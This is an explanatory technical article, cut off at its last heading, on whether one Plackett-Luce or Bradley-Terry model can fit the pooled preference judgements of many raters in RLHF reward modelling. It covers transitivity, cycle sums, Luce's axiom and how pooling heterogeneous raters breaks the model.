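# Whether one Plackett-Luce model fits the preference judgements of many raters

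## How raters' rankings become one preference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models using people's judgements of the models' responses. It suits tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a poem or politely refusing a dangerous request, where most people can pick the better of two responses more easily than they can write a good one. The people who judge, called raters, usually follow written instructions that name principles, the best known of which are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A computer cannot maximise these judgements directly, so developers first fit a statistical model of choice that gives every response a single number.

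The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, is the usual model for choices between two responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to longer rankings. Both have long been used in sport to turn wins and losses into a strength for each player, and Bradley-Terry is still the most common basis for training on preferences, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A chess player plausibly has something like one strength, but it is much less obvious that a response does when many people judge it by several principles at once.

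### One judgement, from prompt to policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the sequence that became standard. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions. A language model produces between four and nine responses to a single prompt, such as a customer's request for a short story. One of about 40 hired raters reads the prompt, works out as well as possible what its writer wanted, and ranks the responses from best to worst.

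Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The raters take no further part in the training. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that score well.

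The shift has a brake on it. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, π is the policy and π_ref is the model from which it started. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that start, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty matters because the reward model has learned only from responses that raters saw, and its numbers become unreliable far away from them.

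### The Plackett-Luce formula

The reward model has to learn its numbers from rankings, and this is where the model of choice comes in. Give each response a score s, and call the exponential of the score, e^s, its weight. Under the Plackett-Luce model a rater fills first place by picking a response with probability proportional to its weight, fills second place in the same way from those that remain, and carries on to the end. The probability of a whole ranking of K responses, best first, is the product of these picks:

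$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose responses A, B and C have weights 9, 3 and 1. A takes first place with probability 9/13. B then takes second place over C with probability 3/4, which leaves C last. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 9/13 × 3/4 = 27/52, or about 52%. The reverse ranking has probability 1/13 × 3/12 = 1/52, or about 2%.

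A comes ahead of C in three rankings: A, B, C (probability 27/52), A, C, B (9/52) and B, A, C (27/130). These probabilities add up to 9/10, which is A's weight divided by the sum of A's and C's weights, 9/(9 + 1). The result doesn't depend on B's weight, because picking B first only postpones the choice between A and C, and the odds are still 9 to 1 when the rater makes it. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) show the same cancellation algebraically in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*.

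What is left is the Bradley-Terry model. In terms of scores,

$$P(A \succ C) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_C}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_C)}},$$

so the log odds, the logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that C wins, equal the difference between the two scores. A lead of one point means a win 73% of the time.

Rankings do not fully determine the scores, because the probability of a ranking depends only on the differences between scores. Weights of 90, 30 and 10 give every ranking the same probability as 9, 3 and 1, because multiplying the weights by ten adds the same constant to every score for the prompt. This constant can differ between prompts, so a reward of 5 for a story and 2 for a recipe is not evidence that the story is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measure. Developers choose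 the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the rewards so that answers written by their raters averaged zero.

The spread of the scores does affect the probabilities. Doubling all three scores turns the weights into 81, 9 and 1, and raises A's chance of beating B from 75% to 90%. The gap between two scores measures how reliably one response beats the other, which may differ from how much better it is.

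### Splitting rankings into pairs

Few developers fit the full Plackett-Luce formula to rankings. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine, and trained the reward model to maximize the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed winners. Many pairs from the same ranking share a response. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in training.

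Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that splitting rankings into pairs and using the full Plackett-Luce formula both converge on the right scores if the Plackett-Luce model is true and rewards are a linear function of known features. The full formula produces less random error. Splitting discards what *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) calls the joint structure of the ranking, but it does not bias the answer.

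That guarantee covers only complete rankings. According to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), taking every available pair from a partial ordering and weighting the pairs equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose raters name only the worst of the three responses above, and each of the other two is recorded as beating it. B comes last with probability 60/260 and A with probability 11/260, so recorded wins of A over B outnumber those of B over A by about 5.5 to 1, although the true odds are 3 to 1.

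Much current data avoids the problem by starting from pairs. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that almost everyone now trains on pairwise choices, reduced to a winner and a loser. But Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response is typically compared with only one other, and only once. Public chatbot contests provide far more comparisons per competitor. One that they cite has 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A reward model has to make up for the missing comparisons by generalising from similar text, and a single result gives almost no way to check whether a response has a stable score at all.

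### How the early systems asked about principles

Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers of the 2022 systems adopted these criteria in different ways.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave raters two separate tasks in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In one, raters asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first round of data collection yielded about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The team mostly let raters decide what these terms meant. There was no separate task for honesty, but the team advised raters that "lying isn't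 helpful" and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The team then trained a single reward model on both sets of comparisons.

OpenAI defined its terms at greater length and asked for one overall ranking. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed the instructions could therefore rank the same responses differently in the two phases.

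### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.1, the default in the experiments, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by e^10, or about 22,000. A one-point lead corresponds to raters splitting 73 to 27, so at the exact optimum that split would leave the losing response almost no probability unless its starting probability was much higher than its rival's.

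Direct preference optimization runs the equation backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two responses' rewards. The remaining terms involve only the policy and its starting point. Developers can put them into the Bradley-Terry probability and adjust the policy until the observed winners become likely, without fitting a reward model or running reinforcement learning.

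Direct preference optimization simplifies training but keeps the same assumption about raters. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, their rewritten reward can represent every set of preferences that fits the Plackett-Luce model. It cannot represent any others, because each response still has a score, now stored in the policy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, likewise describe converting pairwise preferences into separate scores as an approximation that the method keeps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the method inherits the old problem of aggregating many raters' preferences, because it does not determine whose preferences count.

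### Four claims in one assumption

Anyone who fits one Plackett-Luce model to pooled judgements is committed to four claims:

1. Each response to a prompt has one score, whatever other responses stand beside it.
2. The randomness in raters' choices has the particular form that the formula implies.
3. All raters share the same scores.
4. The principles combine in the same way in every comparison.

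These assumptions are worth separating because they fail for different reasons and need different fixes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar assumptions behind Bradley-Terry, says that practice often violates them, and mentions Plackett-Luce among the extensions this motivates. But Plackett-Luce doesn't help with these failures, because it makes exactly the same predictions about pairs, so pairwise data that don't fit Bradley-Terry won't fit Plackett-Luce either.

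Giving each response a single score can fail to represent the preferences of even one rater applying one principle. A plain answer may seem good next to another plain answer but dull next to a vivid one, and a fixed score for the plain answer can't capture that difference. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, explicitly state the assumption that excludes such effects. They characterise the model by repeated picking from the remaining responses, together with Luce's choice axiom, under which the other responses on offer do not affect the choice between two.

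Sun and colleagues derive Bradley-Terry by supposing that a rater adds a personal bias to each response's true score and picks the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds that the curve must have a fixed width. A normal curve gives Thurstone's model instead, and the two models' predictions hardly differ in the middle range. For example, if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time under Bradley-Terry and about 91% under Thurstone. The difference is larger if both figures are 95%, when C should beat A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 2,000 under Thurstone. Assuming the wrong curve mostly distorts the sizes of large score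 gaps, and it can do so while leaving the responses in the correct order.

Disagreement between raters does not by itself refute the claim that they share scores. If A has weight 9 and B has weight 3, two raters who both follow the model will agree about A and B only 62.5% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, but neither figure settles whether the raters shared scores. The claim does rule out systematic disagreement. The derivation by Sun and colleagues assumes that biases are drawn afresh for each comparison, so a rater who marks down long responses on every prompt violates that assumption. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) drops the claim of shared scores and gives each type of person a separate reward function, with a Bradley-Terry model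 within each type.

The claim about principles can fail even if every rater follows the same instructions exactly. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most tasks. But they were to prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes fields such as medicine or law. Under that rule, how much a small untruth counts against a response depends on which response it is compared with.

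Average results can look good despite such failures. Bai and colleagues checked whether score gaps predicted how often raters chose the higher-scoring response. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone predicted this very well, and one trained on both principles was slightly underconfident. But this check averages over all pairs with the same score gap, so a model can do well on it while being overconfident about some pairs and underconfident about others. Detecting those errors requires conditions on particular sets of responses, which the formula also provides.

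## What the model requires of the data

The Plackett-Luce formula implies four conditions on how often raters prefer one response to another. From weakest to strongest, they are the absence of majority cycles, strong stochastic transitivity, zero cycle sums, and independence of irrelevant alternatives across whole rankings. Data that break one condition also break every stronger one.

Given three responses to one prompt, raters might prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. The conditions differ in how often they then allow raters to prefer A to C. The percentages here are true probabilities, but in a small sample the observed percentages can break any of the limits below by chance.

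### No majority cycle

In a majority cycle, most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The example would contain one if A beat C only 45% of the time. No scores can reproduce a majority cycle in Bradley-Terry, or in any other model where the higher-scoring response wins more than half the time, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

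Formally, the condition is weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that this is ordinary transitivity applied to the relation of winning at least half the time. If no pair is tied, the condition is the same as having no majority cycles.

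If raters have compared every pair, checking every set of three items is enough to rule out longer cycles as well. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats D. The condition on A, B and C means that A does not lose to C. The condition on A, C and D then means that A does not lose to D, so the four items cannot form a cycle.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

Weak transitivity restricts only which response wins more often. Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts how often it wins. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The reasoning is that C is a weaker opponent than B, so A should do no worse against it. A moderate version, which lies between the two, requires only that A's win rate against C be at least the smaller of the other two rates.

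| Condition | A over C, if A over B is 60% and B over C is 60% | A over C, if A over B is 60% and B over C is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 60% | more than 60% |
| Strong transitivity | at least 60% | at least 70% |
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 69.2% | exactly 77.8% |

Definitions vary slightly. *Is Complexity the Problem?* uses a strong version: if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C strictly more often than either of those rates. A figure of 60% in the first column would fail that version and 61% would pass, but the Bradley-Terry model rules out both.

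*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls strong transitivity a very demanding condition, and sensible raters can violate it. Suppose B and C are the same essay, except that C has a spelling mistake, and 95% of raters prefer B to C. Suppose also that 55% of raters prefer A, an essay in a different style, to B. Strong transitivity then requires at least 95% of raters to prefer A to C. But one spelling mistake in C is unlikely to win over most of the raters who dislike A's style, so something like 57% is more believable. That would satisfy moderate transitivity but fall far short of what strong transitivity requires.

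Statisticians have a practical reason to assume the strong version anyway. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proved that under this version they can estimate win probabilities with an error that shrinks as the number of items grows, while under the weak and moderate versions they cannot estimate them meaningfully.

Random utility models describe raters who pick whichever response they value more at the time, and Sun and colleagues derived Bradley-Terry from one of these models. Choosing this way does not guarantee strong transitivity by itself. Strong transitivity follows if the random part of each response's value, called the noise, is independent and identically distributed, meaning that every response gets its own separate draw from the same distribution. A's chance of beating B then depends only on the gap between their scores, and one rising curve converts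 gaps into chances for every pair. If A leads B and B leads C, A's lead over C is at least as large as either of those leads, so its win rate is at least as high.

The guarantee disappears if the noise has a different distribution for different responses, as *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) notes. A small example shows how badly things can then go:

- Raters always value A, a plain answer, at 3.
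- They value B, a risky joke, at 5 with probability 40% and at 2 otherwise.
- They value C, an unusual approach, at 4 with probability 60% and at 1 otherwise.

All the draws are independent. A beats B whenever the joke falls flat, which is 60% of the time. C beats A 60% of the time. B beats C whenever B is worth 5, and also when B is worth 2 and C is worth 1, for a total of 40% + 24% = 64%. These majorities form a cycle, although every rater picked the response they valued more in every comparison. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) builds random utility models for data with such cycles. A failure of transitivity is therefore evidence against a shared noise distribution, but it does not show that raters are careless or irrational.

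### Zero cycle sums

Bradley-Terry is stricter than strong transitivity because it determines A's exact win rate against C. The odds between two responses are the ratio of their weights, so the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The odds of A over C must then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, which is a win rate of 69.2%.

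Now suppose that raters in fact prefer A to C 60% of the time. The data contain no majority cycle, since A beats both rivals and B beats C, and they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, since 60% is no lower than either of the other win rates. Bradley-Terry still does not fit them. A 60% win rate has log odds of 0.405, so A's score must be 0.405 above B's and B's must be 0.405 above C's. A's score should then be 0.811 above C's, but A's 60% win rate over C implies a difference of only 0.405. Collecting more judgements will not remove this discrepancy. Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's normal curve will not remove it either, because A would then have to beat C 69.4% of the time.

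The cycle sum measures the discrepancy. It adds up the log odds that each response beats the previous one, going from A to B to C and back to A. The log odds are negative when the previous response wins more often. Here the total is 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.405.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states the general theorem. Draw a point for each response to a prompt and a line between every two responses that raters have compared. Assume that the lines connect all the points, directly or indirectly, and that no response wins any comparison 100% of the time. Write ℓ with two subscripts for the log odds that one response beats another. Scores that reproduce all the log odds exactly exist if and only if

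$$\ell_{i_1 i_2} + \ell_{i_2 i_3} + \dots + \ell_{i_K i_1} = 0$$

for every loop of responses. When such scores exist, they are unique apart from the usual added constant.

If the scores exist, each log odds is a difference between two scores, so every score in a loop is added once and subtracted once, and the loop sums to zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can construct the scores. We give one response a score of zero, then score each other response by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons from it to that reference response. Any two chains give the same score, because going out along one and back along the other makes a closed trip, which sums to zero. This construction fails in the example because, with C as the reference, the direct comparison gives A a score of 0.405 and the route through B gives it 0.811.

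The idea is much older than its use for language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the version that multiplies odds to I. J. Good in 1955. They also give an equivalent form, the product rule, which is useful for interpreting raters' inconsistencies. If each pair of three items A, B and C is judged once, independently, the judgements can form a cycle in two directions: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. The product rule requires the two cycles to be equally likely.

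Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they then prefer A to C 69.2% of the time. If the three judgements are independent, the circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has a probability of 11.1%, and so does the reverse circle, so about 22% of such triples are circular even when the model is exactly right. If raters instead preferred A to C only 60% of the time, which would violate the model, the two probabilities would be 14.4% and 9.6%. A dataset can therefore contain circular judgements and still fit the model, but an excess of circles in one direction is evidence against it.

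Hamilton and colleagues also describe a 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber. Reversing a circle of judgements leaves every response's win total unchanged. If win totals contain all the information about the scores, a circle and its reverse must be equally likely, and Bradley-Terry follows. Fitting the model therefore assumes that, once we know which pairs raters compared and how often each response won, knowing which opponents a response beat adds no information about the scores.

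The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of responses. Nine responses form 36 pairs, but eight score differences determine all the others, which leaves 28 independent loops around which the differences must add up to zero. Four responses leave three loops, and two leave none, so Bradley-Terry can fit any single pair perfectly. Sun and colleagues observed that raters typically compare a response with only one other. Such data contain no loops and cannot fail the test, so passing it doesn't support the model. The assumption still has consequences, because the reward model's scores imply a win rate for every pair that nobody compared. Loops do occur in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two language models' answers, and Xing found larger cyclic patterns there than sampling noise would explain.

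Raters who agree completely about quality can still produce non-zero cycle sums if they pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. In Xing's model, the log odds equal the quality gap multiplied by the attention that raters pay to that comparison, plus any default leaning. If the true qualities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the gap between A and C is twice each of the other two gaps. If raters are also half as attentive when comparing A with C as in the other comparisons, all three log odds are equal, as in the 60% example. Attention that is the same for every pair only rescales the scores.

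If the cycle sums are zero, one set of scores can describe the choices, but those scores may not measure what the raters were supposed to judge. Suppose, in the same model, that raters have a fixed preference for concise answers, which adds the same bonus to a given response in every comparison. The cycle sums stay at zero and the scores exist, but each score is now quality plus a bonus for brevity.

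### Drawing winners and losers independently

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach the same boundary from another direction. Suppose that, for a given prompt, someone draws the winner from one distribution, p₊, and the loser from another, p₋, without letting either draw influence the other. The odds of finding y as the winner over y′, rather than the reverse, are then

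$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)} = \frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}.$$

This is a ratio of two weights, one for each response, so Bradley-Terry holds. The score of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that if preferences fit Bradley-Terry, some pair of independent distributions would produce exactly the same preferences.

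For example, suppose A, B and C appear equally often as losers, and appear as winners in the ratio 9:6:4. Then A beats B 60% of the time (9 to 6), B beats C 60% of the time (6 to 4), and A beats C 69.2% of the time (9 to 4). No choice of the winner and loser distributions gives 60% for all three pairs. To produce that pattern, the distribution of winners would have to depend on the loser. Raters create this kind of dependence when they reward a response for brevity if its rival rambles, but for detail if its rival is curt.

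However, checking whether winners and losers are independent in a real dataset is not a valid test of the model. Raters never compare a response with itself, so if the responses are A, B and C and A won, the loser must be B or C. The recorded winners and losers are therefore dependent even if the preferences fit Bradley-Terry perfectly. The theorem guarantees only that some process with independent winners and losers would produce the same win rates.

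Developers can also construct data that meets the condition. Pukdee and colleagues mention data in which one generator produces the good responses and another produces the bad ones. Bradley-Terry fits such data automatically, even though no rater has judged the responses. The score then measures how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to produce a given response.

### Luce's choice axiom and near-duplicates

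The conditions so far concern pairs. For choices from longer lists, Plackett-Luce also needs the axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. For any group of responses that includes A, the probability of picking A from the full list must equal the probability that the pick falls in the group, multiplied by the probability of picking A when the rater sees only that group. If A, B and C have weights of 9, 3 and 1, for instance, a rater picks A from all three with probability 9/13. That equals 12/13, the probability that the pick is A or B, times 9/12, the probability of picking A over B.

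*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives an equivalent form of the axiom, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which states that the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on which other responses are available. Luce proved that, if every response has some chance of being chosen over every other, the axiom holds exactly when raters choose responses with probabilities proportional to positive weights, as in the Plackett-Luce formula. The axiom therefore implies the Bradley-Terry model for pairs, and so zero cycle sums.

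Plackett-Luce applies the axiom to every place in the ranking, with the same weights throughout, which is why B's weight cancelled out of the odds between A and C earlier. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) states the general rule that deleting responses from a Plackett-Luce ranking leaves a Plackett-Luce ranking of the rest, with unchanged weights. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether a rater ranked only four responses or ranked nine before somebody removed five. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) makes this point about the model in general.

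The classic objection, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised in a 1960 review of Luce's book, concerns options that are almost the same. Suppose raters split evenly between a funny story and a sad one, and we then add a copy of the sad story with one word changed. Raters who preferred the funny story still do, and the rest pick either sad version at random. The funny story should keep its 50%, and each sad story should get 25%. But that changes the odds between the funny story and the original sad one from 1:1 to 2:1, which the axiom forbids. Plackett-Luce keeps those odds even and gives each story a third, so adding the copy lowers the funny story's predicted share from 50% to 33%.

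In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) make the same argument with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". They conclude that human preferences for text cannot satisfy the axiom, since almost any message has others virtually equivalent to it. Near-duplicates are especially likely in preference data, because the responses to a prompt often come from a single language model.

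Plackett-Luce rankings arise when a rater sorts responses by score plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The noise is not independent for two stories that differ by a word, because a rater who is in the mood for one is also in the mood for the other.

### When pairs fit and rankings do not

Near-duplicates also show why passing every test on pairs is not enough. In a thought experiment adapted from Xu and colleagues, 60% of raters want a sad story and 40% want a funny one, and the options are two near-identical sad stories and one funny story. When raters compare two stories at a time, each sad story beats the funny one 60% of the time, and the two sad stories split evenly. The cycle sum is zero, and Bradley-Terry fits exactly with a weight of 3 for each sad story and 2 for the funny one.

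With those weights, Plackett-Luce implies that the funny story comes first in 25% of rankings, second in 30% and last in 45%. It actually comes first in 40%, last in 60%, and never second, because no rater has a reason to place it between two copies of the same story. Checking only the pairwise win rates would not reveal this mismatch.

Pairwise win rates omit much of the information in full rankings. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so the ranking probabilities have five free parameters, and win rates determine only three of them. With four responses, win rates determine six of 23. Plackett-Luce fixes the rest, but pairwise data cannot test whether it does so correctly.

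The difference matters when developers change the form of the question. If raters name only their favourite of the three stories, each sad story gets 30% of the votes and the funny one gets 40%. The formula then gives the funny story the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer both sad stories to it.

Xu and colleagues reproduced this reversal with a real reward model. They used one prompt, asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and two sources of responses: GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When each training question included one response from each source, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. When each question included one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses,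 accuracy fell below 50% and the reward model favoured GPT-3.5. The simulated raters chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both cases, but in the second case those choices were split among three similar responses.

A test with one prompt and simulated raters cannot show how often this failure happens in practice, and the choice of a three-to-one mix made it more likely. The failure also depends on the format of the judgements. If raters rank all the responses and developers split the complete rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, each sad story still beats the funny one in 60% of their pairs, and the resulting order is correct.

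### Proportional hazards

Survival analysis, which studies waiting times such as the time until a patient relapses, gives another view of what Plackett-Luce excludes. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among those still waiting. In the proportional hazards model, which David Cox introduced in 1972, each patient's hazard is a shared baseline multiplied by a constant personal factor. If exactly one patient relapses at some moment, the probability that it is a particular patient equals that patient's factor divided by the sum of the factors of everyone still waiting. The baseline cancels out, leaving the Plackett-Luce rule for filling the next place in a ranking. *Efficient Bayesian Inference in the Cox Model via Rank-Ordered Likelihood* (2026) uses this match to treat survival data as rankings.

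Statisticians have fitted ranking models as Cox models for decades. According to *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), Allison and Christakis showed how to do this in 1994. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, describes the match between the two kinds of model as relatively little known and applies it to training language models.

We can picture the match for responses as a rater lowering a bar from the top of a scale of value and picking each response when the bar reaches it. The distance the bar has fallen corresponds to time. Under proportional hazards, the relative chances of picking A or B next, if the bar has reached neither, are the same at every height. So if A has the larger factor, A is more likely than B to be worth more than any given amount.

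A polarising response breaks this pattern. The risky joke is more likely than the plain answer to be worth more than 4, but less likely to be worth more than 2.5. Nagpal argues that this will probably make Plackett-Luce misestimate preferences on polarising subjects. But rankings show only the order of responses, not how much raters value them. With only the joke and the plain answer to compare, raters split 40 to 60, which Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. The mismatch appeared only when a third response was added and the preferences formed a loop.

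## How pooling different raters can break the model

A reward model usually receives the prompt, the responses and the judgement, but not the rater's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the model. Its example is a chatbot for college applicants whose developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. The pooled judgements therefore count against the grant information, although poorer users may need it to work out whether they can afford college.

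A Bradley-Terry model may fit the richer users' judgements perfectly, and another may fit the poorer users' judgements perfectly, but generally no single Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled judgements perfectly. Pooling averages the two groups' win rates, and no single set of scores need produce those averages.

### Three consistent groups, one inconsistent pool

Suppose three groups of equal size judge responses A, B and C. Every rater follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly, with a weight of 9 for the group's first choice, 3 for its second and 1 for its third. The groups differ only in how they rank the responses.

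| Group | Order | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | B, C, A | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | C, A, B | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Pool | none | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Within each group, the log odds around the loop add up to zero. In group 1, for example, they are 1.099, 1.099 and −2.197. In the pool, they are 0.134 for every pair and add up to 0.401. The pool therefore contains a majority cycle, which no scores can reproduce. This cycle is a probabilistic version of a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, in which voters with consistent rankings produce a circular majority.

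We can still fit a single Bradley-Terry model. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict the observed total number of wins for each response. Each response here wins 53.3% of the time against one rival and 46.7% against the other, so it wins exactly half its comparisons overall. The best-fitting model therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

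Complete rankings lead to the same scores. The orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each make up 20% of the pooled rankings, and the other three orders make up 13.3% each. The best-fitting Plackett-Luce model predicts 16.7% for each of the six. Someone who saw only the fitted scores would think that raters had no preference among the responses, although every rater prefers their group's first choice to its last 90% of the time.

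The inconsistency appears only when we combine judgements from different raters. If one rater judges all three pairs independently, the circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has a probability of 5.6%, and so does the reverse circle. Bradley-Terry requires these two probabilities to be equal. If a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair, they are 15.2% and 10.2%.

Two groups of raters are enough to produce a cycle if they differ in size and in how strong their preferences are. Suppose 40% of raters give A, B and C weights of 81, 9 and 1, while the other 60% have the opposite order and milder preferences, with weights of 1, 3 and 9. The pool prefers A to B 51% of the time and B to C 51% of the time, because in each pair the minority chooses the first item 90% of the time, while the majority chooses the second only 75% of the time. Between A and C, the minority's preference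 for A has little room to grow and rises only to 99%, while the majority's preference for C rises to 90%. The pool therefore prefers C to A 54.5% of the time.

### Raters who agree on the order

Pooling can break the model even when all raters agree about which response is better. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent every mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Its example has two equally common types of rater. One type scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 1, 2 and 4. Both types like the third response best and the first least.

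In the pool, the second response beats the first 73.1% of the time and the third beats the second 80.6% of the time. Bradley-Terry then requires the third to beat the first 91.9% of the time, but the true figure is 91.7%. The figures differ because the curve from score gaps to win rates flattens near 100%, so the second type's stronger preference adds less to a win rate that is already high.

The model is wrong here, but the error would be hard to detect. Even if we knew the other two win rates exactly, we would need about 80,000 judgements of the remaining pair before the discrepancy reached two standard errors. We therefore can't tell whether the misfit matters from a proof that mixtures generally fail to fit. It depends on how much raters differ, and in what way.

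### Division that looks like indifference

In other cases the pooled data fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, but the scores are still misleading. Suppose half the raters give A, B and C weights of 9, 3 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 3 and 9. Their preferences cancel, so every pair splits 50 to 50. There is no cycle and all the log odds are zero, so one model with three equal scores reproduces every win rate, just as it would if every rater had tossed a coin each time.

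Collecting more anonymous comparisons does not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator that minimises a total loss over such comparisons can reliably recover how much score gaps vary between raters. No method can reliably recover the ranking by average score either. To see why, suppose every rater scores A one point above B, so that A wins 73% of the time. Now suppose one rater in a hundred scores A a hundred points above B and the rest are indifferent. The average gap is still one point, but A wins only 50.5% of the time. By making the minority smaller and its score gap larger, we can bring A's win rate as close to 50% as we like without changing the average gap.

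Other kinds of data can reveal the division. In the example with two opposed groups, B comes second in 54% of complete rankings because it is everyone's middle choice, but under the fitted model it would do so in only 33%. Repeated comparisons can also reveal the division. If the same rater compares A and C twice, independently, the two answers match 82% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the indifferent one. Methods that try to recover the groups also start from knowing which judgements came from the same rater.

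### When pooling does no harm

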